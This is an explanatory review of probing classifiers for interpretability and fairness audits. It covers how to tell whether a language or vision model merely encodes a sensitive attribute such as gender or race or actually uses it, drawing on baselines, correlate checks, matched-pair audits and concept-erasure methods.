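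Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in a separate 2021 paper, compares the representation with a chosen baseline more directly. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline, such as the model's initial word embeddings, and another on the baseline and the representation together. The second probe's improvement over the first shows what the representation adds. Comparing a probe trained on the baseline alone with one trained on the representation alone can mislead, because a deeper layer may have lost some of the information in the embeddings while adding something new. The loss then offsets some or all of the gain in the score.

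### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes that every probe score be read against two reference points. The floor f is the score that simple features of the input can reach without the model's representation. The ceiling c is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom. If the probe scores s, the share of the headroom it recovers is

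U = (s − f) / (c − f)

A probe scores 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. Garg uses accuracy for categories and R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, for numerical targets.

Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, reported that linear probes could read the coordinates of places from Llama-2, a family of open language models, when the model was given only their names. Garg computed a floor from two- to four-letter fragments of the names, which carry some information about location because place names in Poland look different from those in Peru. For places around the world, the floor was 0.61 and the probe on the largest model scored 0.91. With the ceiling set to 1, the probe recovered (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77% of the headroom. For places within New York City, the probe scored 0.36 against a floor of 0.33, and recovered 4%. The names of New York locations often contain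 a borough or a street number, and the published score is no evidence that the model represents location beyond what the names reveal.

Garg set the ceiling to 1 there, having no way to estimate its true value. This makes a positive U too low, and a floor that misses some useful feature of the text makes U too high, so the figure is approximate.

In a controlled experiment, Garg could calculate both the floor and the ceiling exactly. Small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies into a single estimate. Garg probed them for the studies' total precision, which depends partly on how much the true effects vary between studies, and the model has to infer that variation. On data with more sampling noise, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom on the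 original data and 82% on the noisier data, so the models were extracting about the same share of the available information. Conditional probing would have missed this, because the gain over the floor roughly halved.

### The chatbot's picture of its user

Garg's most relevant case for sensitive attributes is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024). They wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them, so they looked for a "user model" inside the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat.

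"Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI" used conversations written by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat because no large collection of real conversations labelled with the users' characteristics was available. For a male user, the prompt included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." This produced between 2,400 and 4,500 conversations for each of age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the conversations and agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could not reliably judge education unless the user mentioned it.

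To read the user model, Chen and colleagues appended a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and trained linear probes on the representation of that sentence's last word. They trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message, without the extra sentence, and used these for steering, which means adding a vector to the model's representation while it writes. They called the second set "control probes", which are unrelated to control tasks.

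For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model in opposite directions along the probe's weights and asked GPT-4 which answer belonged to which kind of user. GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of the questions. In one example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

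Garg trained a classifier on only the wording of the released conversations, without using a language model. It uses counts of single words, pairs of words and short runs of letters, weighted so that common ones matter less.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Steering probe | Word-count floor (95% interval) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.50 |
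| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.33 |

All four reading probes score within the floor's interval, and all four steering probes score below its central estimate. The headroom is too small for U to mean much. U is −0.24 for education only because it divides a difference of a point or less by a headroom of about three points. The classifier did just as well on the user's side of the conversations alone (0.91 to 0.98), so it was not relying on how the chatbot answered.

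The accuracies are therefore no evidence either way on whether Llama-2-Chat works out anything about its users beyond what their words plainly reveal. The conversations were written to display the attribute, so a probe could reach 0.97 whether the model had an elaborate picture of its user or none at all. Garg makes the same point, and says that a real test would need conversations whose wording does not cue the attribute.

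Chen and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They noted that accuracy generally rose with depth, which suggested to them that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the reading probe uses the representation of the last word of a fixed sentence, which in the early layers can have absorbed little of the preceding conversation. Accuracy would rise as later layers added information from the conversation, whether that information was a judgement about the user or a trace of the words used.

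The floor doesn't affect the steering results, because steering along the probes' directions can change what the chatbot says about flights to Hawaii, which a word counter cannot do. But these results don't show whether the model uses the same directions when it isn't being steered.

By contrast, a claim about the Othello model holds up against a demanding floor. Garg's strongest floor was given which player had placed each disc and when, but did not compute which discs had since been flipped. It classified about 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black and white stones got 74%, below the floor. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99%, recovering 92% of the headroom between the floor and the ceiling, which is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. A record of who moved where is not enough to reach 99%, so the model's representation must reflect the flips.

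### Is the probe reading a correlate?

A probe can beat a word-count baseline by relying on a different attribute from the one it is meant to detect. If most nurses in the data are women, a representation of occupation will help predict gender. One would expect a probe to use occupation when doing so raises accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may do so even when it gains no accuracy.

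A small example shows why. Imagine a representation with two numbers. The first, g, is positive for women and negative for men, and larger when the cue is stronger. The second, o, is positive for nursing and negative for engineering. There are four texts:

| Text | g | o | Distance from boundary, using g only | Distance from boundary, using g and o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, faint cue, nursing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
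| Woman, strong cue, engineering | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Man, faint cue, engineering | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Man, strong cue, nursing | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only g classifies all four texts correctly, and the closest ones lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe with equal weights on g and o, which measures distance as (g + o)/√2, also classifies all four correctly, but the closest texts are 1.41 away. Many classifiers are trained to find the boundary with the largest such margin. Logistic regression approaches it too, if the groups are perfectly separable and training continues indefinitely. So the fitted "gender probe" gives occupation as much weight as gender. Occupation does not predict gender in these data, since it matches the stereotype in only two of the four texts, but it gets this weight because those two are the closest to the g-only probe's boundary.

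The general proof follows the same idea. It starts with a clean probe, which uses only the concept, and supposes that some other feature indicates the correct label for the examples nearest the probe's boundary. Tilting the probe slightly towards that feature moves those examples away from the boundary. The other examples were already farther away, so the margin grows. The clean probe therefore cannot have the largest margin. The proof assumes that the concept and the other feature occupy separate parts of the representation and that the concept alone allows perfect accuracy. These assumptions ought to favour a clean probe, and real representations are messier. Real probes are also trained with early stopping and penalties on large weights, so the size of the tilt will vary.

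Kumar and colleagues also got good probe scores for a concept that the representation should not have contained. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "never" or "nobody", so that the model could not learn to rely on negation. Then they probed it for negation. When negation and contradiction were unrelated in the probe's data, the probe scored about 50%, which is consistent with the representation not containing negation. As they made negation accompany contradiction more often, the probe's accuracy on the same model rose, because the probe was detecting contradiction. If two labels agree in 80% of examples, a perfect detector of one is 80% accurate on the other.

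### Topics that stand in for people

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, show how this could matter for chatbots. Conversations written to display an attribute make it look much easier to decode than it ordinarily is. The researchers used two collections of real conversations rather than role-played ones, with about 34,500 conversations in all from more than 2,700 people who had reported their own characteristics. Linear probes trained on two open models did far worse than those of Chen and colleagues. On macro F1, which balances false alarms against misses and averages the result over groups, the best scores out of 100 were around 40 with all groups included and around 70 for two groups of equal size.

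They then added a question at the end of each conversation, for instance what salary to ask for in a new job, and looked at what predicted the answer. The advice differed only slightly between demographic groups. Where the difference in recommended salary was statistically significant, it averaged $342 between the two most distant groups, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. In regressions on dozens of features, including emotion, politeness and reading ease, the topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it.

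A direct comparison for one model, Gemma 3, gives the average gap in recommended salary between two users:

| | Same demographic group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds roughly $170 to $190 to the gap, and changing the group adds $4 to $25. But people do not choose topics at random. Younger users talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they were told to ask for slightly less. When Neplenbroek and colleagues included topic in their regressions, the demographic features' influence dropped by about 15%. The rest could come from the attributes themselves or from correlates that the regressions did not include.

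The study did not test what the probes detected. In data like these, though, a probe for age could score above chance by detecting job hunting, and an auditor might conclude that the model had inferred its users' ages. The auditor could just as easily make the opposite mistake of assuming that a model with no representation of age treats all ages alike. Such a model can still give younger people different advice because it responds to what they talk about.

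### How to separate an attribute from its correlates

If a dataset has 800 texts by women about topic A and 200 about topic B, and 200 texts by men about topic A and 800 about topic B, a probe that detects only the topic will predict the author's gender with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80.

The quickest check is to stratify, which means scoring the probe separately within each topic. When every text is about topic A, the topic-only probe cannot tell the women from the men, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. A probe that detects gender independently of topic should keep most of its score. Kumar and colleagues suggest a sharper version of the check: look only at the cases where the correlate points the wrong way, here the 200 women on topic B and the 200 men on topic A. The topic-only probe gets every one of them wrong. They summarise the result as a spuriousness score,

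ψ = |1 − a/a*|

where a is the probe's accuracy on these cases and a* is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same cases. They obtain the clean probe by training on texts that all have the same value of the correlate, so that the correlate cannot help. If the clean probe gets 90% and the ordinary one 63%, then ψ is 0.3. The topic-only probe has a ψ of 1.

Stratifying can reveal that a probe relies on topic, but it doesn't change the probe, which may do badly within topics even when gender is decodable there. Matching addresses this by changing the training data as well as the test data. The researcher keeps 200 women and 200 men on each topic and fits a new probe to these 800 texts, in which topic carries no information about gender. This discards 60% of the data in our example, and matching on several correlates at once can leave very little, which brings the usual problems of small samples.

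Both methods work only for correlates that someone has recorded, and only at the level of detail recorded. In one of the two collections that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, 22 topics cover only 70% of the conversations. The topics are also broad, so a conversation about hostels and one about yachts may both be labeled "travel".

With matched pairs, researchers don't need a list of correlates. If two texts are identical except that one has "she" where the other has "he", their topic, style and length are the same, and any difference in the representation comes from the pronoun. One drawback is that the task is easy, and every model in Hai and Li's experiments scored 1.0. It is better to use the pairs to test a probe trained on ordinary texts. If changing the pronoun barely changes the probe's output, the probe was relying on something else. Researchers also have to be sure that the edit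 changes only one thing, since a new first name can suggest a different age or social class as well as a different gender. Many attributes can't be edited cleanly at all. For example, nobody knows how to alter an X-ray so that it shows the same patient with a different self-reported race.

When editing is impossible, the researcher can test the probe on data collected in a different way, where the accidental correlations may not hold. Garg trained a classifier on the conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote for Chen and colleagues and tested it on those that Llama-2-Chat wrote. Its accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for age, from 0.92 to 0.76 for gender and from 0.96 to 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The classifier had evidently learned, in part, how GPT-3.5 portrays an old person or a woman. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their probes on a mix of both sources, so the same kind of cue could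 have contributed to their accuracies.

Research on whether language models represent truth shows how much the choice of data can affect the result. Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and Garg compared some of their results with the accuracy achievable from word counts alone. For statements of the form "x is larger than y", that accuracy is 99%, because a statement that begins with a large number is usually true. A probe trained on these statements and tested on "x is smaller than y" got 7% right on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 55% on the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's probe had learned something that correlates with truth in the first set and with falsehood in the second.

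Training on both kinds of statement breaks that link. A probe trained this way reached 97%, against a floor of 49%, on statements about Spanish words and their English translations, which don't involve the size of numbers. A correlate found only in the wording of number comparisons could not have produced that result, although some other feature common to all the true statements still might have. Failures to transfer are harder to interpret, because the probe may have relied on a correlate or the model may represent the same attribute differently in the new data. Fitting a new probe to the new data can help to tell which.

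## Why would a model carry an attribute that it does not use?

Suppose a probe reads patients' sex from a pneumonia model, and its score passes the checks for luck, memorisation, surface cues and correlates. The model may still not use sex to detect pneumonia, just as the output of the network with head (1, 0) never depended on the attribute. A model can carry information it doesn't use because that information arrives with the input, and removing it would do little to reduce the training loss.

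### How unused information gets in and stays

The early layers of an image network respond to general features such as edges and textures, which help with almost any visual task and preserve much of the image. Even layers with random weights preserve much of it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fed artificial images to an untrained copy of AlexNet, an older image classifier. A linear probe on its last convolutional layer identified an object's colour perfectly. Other images showed a large letter built from small copies of a different letter, and probes identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

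Many networks also start with weights trained on an earlier, broader task. A language model needs information about gender to choose between "he" and "she" when it predicts the next word. If a company adapts that model to sort job applications, the new model inherits whatever the old one computed about gender.

Sometimes the task itself reveals something about the attribute. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, studied 13,143 photographs of faces with labels such as "Smiling", "Attractive" and "Male". "Attractive" and "Male" had a correlation of −0.31, so a system that outputs only the "Attractive" label also gives some information about the "Male" label. They call this fundamental leakage, and a network can avoid it only by giving less accurate answers.

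Once the information is in the network, later layers often pass it along even if they don't use it. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its result to the representation it receives, so whatever an early layer adds reaches the end of the network unless a later layer cancels it.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the error in the output. Suppose the output is y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where h₂ holds the attribute and w₂ = 0. A small change in h₂ then changes the loss L at the rate

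∂L/∂h₂ = (∂L/∂y) · w₂ = 0

The loss is the same whatever h₂ contains, so its gradient does not change the earlier weights that produce h₂. Other pressures can still weaken an unused attribute, because many training procedures shrink all weights slightly and a small representation has little spare capacity. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one feature, the irrelevant features generally became less decodable than before training but remained decodable above chance.

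### Properties that could not help the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes would find a property that did not help a model do its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose among the three answers. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular direct objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

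They then froze the models and trained probes on separate sentences in which the property did vary. The probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers. To prevent memorisation, they kept the words that carried the property in the test sentences out of the probe's training sentences. These are the probe accuracies for one model, a recurrent network that averages its representations over the words of a sentence. Chance is 50%.

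| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

With pretrained word vectors, holding a property constant in training changed the probes' accuracy by less than three percentage points for all four models and all three properties. Most of the information about tense evidently came from the pretrained vectors, because accuracy fell by about 20 points when the models started from random ones. Even then, the probes stayed above chance and did about as well whether or not the property had varied in training.

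Some present-tense sentences may have been left in the datasets by mistake, because Ravichander and colleagues identified tense with automatic rules that agreed with an existing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. Their synthetic experiment avoids this problem. A recurrent network received two strings of letters and had to decide whether both began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could tell whether a string contained a c 90.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer.

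In another version, c appeared only in strings that began with a, so it carried some information about the answer. The probe's accuracy was 91.1%, hardly higher than when c was pure noise. Smaller networks solved the task equally well, but c was harder to decode from them, which suggests that spare capacity helps a network retain irrelevant information.

These networks are small and old-fashioned by current standards. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied 19 snapshots from the training of two transformer language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For each concept, such as part of speech, they found the directions that a linear probe uses, and calculated how much of the loss's sensitivity lies along them:

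π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the representation, and Uᵀg is the part of g along the probe's directions. Wang and colleagues compared π with the share expected for random directions, then subtracted the corresponding result for a control task.

Decodability usually rose throughout training. In the larger model, though, the sensitivity measure for six of the twelve concepts, including part of speech, peaked early and then declined. A concept can therefore become easier to decode while the loss becomes relatively less sensitive to it. The measure stayed positive for these six concepts, so the decline is not evidence that the model stopped using them. Amnesic probing is a more direct test of use, because it removes a property and observes the effect on behaviour.

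### Overlearning of race and identity

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, looked for personal information in networks with simple tasks. They trained a classifier, froze it, and tried to predict a different attribute from its last hidden layer. Five of their seven cases were:

| The classifier's task | Its accuracy | Attribute to predict | Best constant guess | Accuracy from the representation |
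|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from faces | 90.4% | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender, from another set of faces | 98.8% | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor, from photographs | 91.4% | Which of 365 scene types | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age, from tweets | 76.2% | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Mortality risk, from health records | 84.3% | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% |

Race and gender were almost unrelated in the first set of faces, so the gender labels carried almost no information about race. Song and Shmatikov then trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, which left no racial differences to learn from. They could still predict the race of new faces from the classifiers' representations, with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy. Presumably, the features that distinguish men from women in a photograph also vary between races.

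Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning and describe the models as having learned to recognise race. Their evidence that the models learned this is weaker than their evidence that race was decodable. They compared their results with guessing, not with an untrained network. They also used a neural network with two hidden layers to predict the attributes, so a linear probe might have scored lower.

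"Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" suggests that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks, partly because attempts to train it away often failed or damaged the main task. But some attempts worked well. One method cut the accuracy of scene recognition from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to guessing, and lowered accuracy on the main task, indoor/outdoor classification, by only 1.6 points.

Stadler and colleagues later proved a more general limit. They measure a representation's usefulness by its gain, the factor by which it improves accuracy over guessing. Raising accuracy from 50% to 90%, for example, is a gain of 90/50 = 1.8. They assume that every input has some chance of receiving each label, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. Under this assumption, a useful representation must also reveal some other attribute, beyond what the task label already reveals, with a gain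 at least as large. The theorem doesn't imply that this attribute is race or anything else that someone would want to protect.

In their experiments, a model trained to detect smiling made it easier to infer whether a person was labelled "White". For each of twelve tasks, they found at least one attribute for which the model improved inference more than it did for the task label itself. When they trained a network to hide the attribute with the largest improvement, a different attribute still improved more than the task label. A developer may therefore be able to hide one sensitive attribute, as in the scene example, but cannot in general expect a useful representation to reveal nothing beyond the task.

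### Information in the wrong place

Even information that a task requires can be present in parts of a network where it has no effect. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty background. Each image contained one to ten shapes, and the model counted them perfectly. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch with a token. Another token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model bases its answer on CLS.

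Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the total count from single tokens. They also used activation patching, which copies part of a representation from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran the model on an image of two objects and on a copy with one object removed. At a chosen layer, they replaced one token in the second run with the corresponding token from the first and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2.

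| Token | Middle layers: count decodable? | Middle layers: does copying change the answer? | Final layers: count decodable? | Final layers: does copying change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Weakly | Yes | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No | Yes | Yes |

The first row describes the object that appears in both images, so copying its token adds no new object. In the middle layers, the copy still moved the answer towards the count in the other image. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the CLS token is still receiving information from the patches at this stage and has finished by the final layers, when the count in the object patches no longer matters. After the last exchange of information between tokens, the patches cannot affect an answer read only from CLS, but a probe can still read the count from the object patches with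 high accuracy.

The evidence for the opposite mismatch, influence without decodability, is less clear. The count may be spread over several tokens, while each probe takes only one as input. Copying a token also copies everything else in it, so the change in the answer could come from something other than the count. In a test with three objects, copying the token of the one remaining object raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The study also covers only one model and 20 pairs of images. Still, it shows that a low probe score for a single token is a poor reason to dismiss that token's influence.

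Both kinds of error matter in an audit for a sensitive attribute. The auditor might find race in a part of the network that has no effect on the diagnosis. The probe might also score poorly on a part that does affect the diagnosis, leading the auditor to overlook it.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mismatch in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that interpret and generate images. Probes could decode spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing directions associated with that pathway damaged performance in general. Removing a single direction associated with image generation had a more specific effect. In BAGEL, the change in accuracy was 16.8 points worse on text puzzles that require spatial imagination than on symbolic puzzles.

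### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists use linear classifiers to predict what a person is looking at from activity in part of the brain. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, they have strong evidence that the activity represents it. For them, a representation has to play a role in the system because of the information it carries.

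The usual defence of the dictum resembles the case for linear probes. A neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs, much as a linear classifier does, so whatever the classifier can read should also be available to the next neuron. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any combination of signals that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain combines the signals that way.

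In their example, a brain-scanning study, a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and with 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore misrepresent their roles.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, distinguish between the experimenter and the rest of the brain as the receiver of a signal. They compare the brain to a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. One heater might run whenever current flows, while another might switch on or off at each pulse. Measuring the current doesn't reveal which kind of heater is at the other end. Similarly, *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that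 a powerful classifier might identify images from activity in the retina, although classifying images is not the retina's main purpose.

The analogy between brains and artificial networks has limits. A brain scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons at each point, and this averaging may cause some odd decoding results. In an artificial network, researchers can record every number exactly. They can also change any of those numbers and run the network again, which is far harder to do in a brain. But a linear probe, just like a classifier for brain scans, picks up any signal that helps it predict the attribute.

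Linking decoding to behaviour can strengthen the evidence that the brain uses the decoded information. In one study, researchers could decode an object's shape category from early visual areas whether or not the person identified the shape correctly, but from the lateral occipital cortex only when the person was right. This suggests that the lateral occipital cortex had more to do with the answer. Ritchie and colleagues consider such correlations helpful but insufficient, because a region may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses.

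### Is decodability still evidence of use?

Finding information about the input in a language model's representations makes it only slightly more likely that the model uses that information. A model can't use information that is absent, but information about the input is almost always present, as Pimentel and colleagues argued for BERT. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts produce different final representations with probability 1 in standard language models.

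"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" proves that a model with random initial weights will almost surely give two different prompts different representations. The distance between the two representations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights make the distance nonzero, which rules out the first case. The paper also proves that ordinary training steps cannot move the weights into that set. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two prompts had the same representation.

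If a prompt contains a cue to a person's gender, the representation preserves that cue in some form. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computing the original text efficiently. A linear probe therefore tests only whether the information is easy to read.

The reply works better just before a linear head. Let the output be y = w·h + c, and suppose that changing only the attribute adds a vector δ to the representation h. The output then changes by w·δ, so if the model uses the attribute, δ cannot be zero. The average representations of the two groups will therefore differ, unless differences in other features happen to cancel δ, and a linear probe with enough data should detect this. The argument fails in earlier layers because later nonlinear layers can use information that no linear probe can read.

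Even at the last layer, a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. Suppose that probes detect 95% of the attributes that models use and 80% of those they ignore, and that we initially think there is a 30% chance that a model uses sex. If the probe succeeds, the chance rises to

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 34%

If the probe fails, the chance that the model uses the attribute falls to about 10%. These figures are invented, but a probe's success is weak evidence of use whenever unused attributes are nearly as decodable as used ones. Ravichander and colleagues note that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one.

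A successful probe is more informative if the attribute became easier to decode during training on the task. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, features that the task required became easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode them perfectly, and irrelevant features became harder to decode. If sex became easier to decode while a network learned to detect pneumonia, that would therefore suggest that sex, or a correlate such as body size, helps with the task. If it did not, sex could still be predictive of pneumonia. When two features in the experiments predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured one, and the other sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training.

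## How can one test whether the model uses the attribute?

To find out whether a model uses an attribute, a researcher has to change something and see whether the output changes. The researcher can edit the input, erase the attribute from the representation, or replace its value with another. Sometimes the researcher can work out the effect of such a change from the model's weights, without making it. These tests support different claims, so their results can differ for the same model without any of them being wrong.

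### Changing the input

One such test, the correspondence audit, is older than language models. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés and found that those with distinctively White-sounding names got substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with distinctively Black-sounding names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls the correspondence audit the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination because the comparison is part of its design.

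The same design works on a model f. The researcher writes matched pairs of inputs, x and x′, that differ only in the cue to the attribute, and averages f(x′) − f(x) over many pairs. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the researcher must run each input several times.

The pairs need to be written carefully. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies the same in both versions. It excludes conditions such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, for which a change of gender would be implausible. The main comparison changes both the patient's gender and first name, and other versions change only one of them. For example, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male" in one version, and in another Keisha becomes Aaliyah, also a Black female name. If changing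 only the name moved the output as much as changing only the gender, the model might be reacting to individual names and not to gender.

A matched pair measures the total effect of the cue, by whatever route it reaches the output. If the two-number pneumonia network read a patient's notes instead of an X-ray, changing "he" to "she" might raise the attribute a from 0 to 1 and also raise the task signal t by 0.2, because the early layers process the symptoms differently. For a head with weights (1, 0) on t and a, the total would rise by 0.2, although the head doesn't use a. With weights (1, 0.5), the total would rise by 0.7. With weights (1, −0.2), the head uses a, but its total wouldn't change because the two effects cancel. Matched pairs can therefore show that a cue changes the decision, which is often what matters to the patient, but not whether the model uses the information that a probe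 found.

The result also applies only to the cue tested. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. The form of the question matters too. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which adds names to otherwise identical applications, the format of the audit had effects as large as those of the names. The test also has to measure the decision itself. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model's association of a surname with an elite university is not, on its own, evidence that the model will favour people with that surname.

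### Comparing the attribute with the model's weights

If the model ends in a linear head with weights w, shifting the final representation by δ changes the output by exactly w·δ. The researcher can therefore calculate the effect from w without running new inputs.

Choosing δ is difficult. If δ is the difference between the two groups' average representations, it includes everything that differs between the groups, and w·δ is the gap between their average outputs. If pneumonia is more common in one group, the gap will reflect that too. The difference between the representations of a matched pair is a better choice, because it contains only what the cue changed.

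The probe's weights v are a poor substitute for δ because they describe a good way to separate the groups, not how the groups differ. In the earlier example of four texts about nurses and engineers, the probe gave equal weight to gender and occupation, so v = (0.71, 0.71). The women's average representation was (2, 0) and the men's was (−2, 0), so δ = (4, 0). A head with w = (0, 1) reads only occupation. Accordingly, w·δ = 0, although w·v = 0.71 might suggest that the head uses gender.

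Neither number will be exactly zero in a real model. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.016. Comparing the size of w·δ with the change needed to alter a decision is more informative than measuring the angle.

When nonlinear layers separate the representation from the output, the weights are no longer enough. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, define a model's sensitivity to an attribute as

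S = ∇f(h)·v

where v is now a vector that represents the attribute and ∇f(h) is the gradient of the output with respect to h. This describes only small changes around one input. Suppose that a later layer computes max(0, a − 0.5). At a = 0 the gradient is zero, but raising a to 1 raises the output by 0.5. A zero gradient on a handful of inputs is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the attribute, and it is safer to make the change and run the rest of the network.

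### Erasing the attribute

If the model uses an attribute, erasing it from the representation should change the output. Let δ be the average representation of the group with a = 1 minus that of the group with a = 0, and let ā be the share of people with a = 1. The simplest method is to replace each representation with its regression residual, the part that group membership does not predict:

h′ = h − δ(a − ā)

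This moves both groups' averages to the overall average. It requires knowing everyone's group, which is usually possible in an experiment but not once the model is in use.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, needs labels only to find the directions it removes. The researcher fits a linear probe v and deletes the component of each representation along it:

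h′ = h − v(v·h)/(v·v)

Now v·h′ = 0 for every input, so the probe can no longer predict the attribute. Other directions may still predict it, so the researcher fits a new probe to h′, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no probe does better than always guessing the larger group.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) removes the linearly decodable information about an attribute in one step. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant answer if and only if the groups defined by the attribute have the same average representation. The "if" direction has a short proof. The usual loss functions are convex, so a linear probe's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average representation. If the groups share an average, some constant answer therefore does at least as well as the probe.

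It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible mean squared change to the representations. For two groups, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ·â(h), where â(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the representation vary together. The quantity â(h) estimates a − ā from the representation alone. Its average differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so subtracting δ·â(h) makes the groups' average representations equal. In effect, LEACE computes a regression residual with an estimated label in place of the true one.

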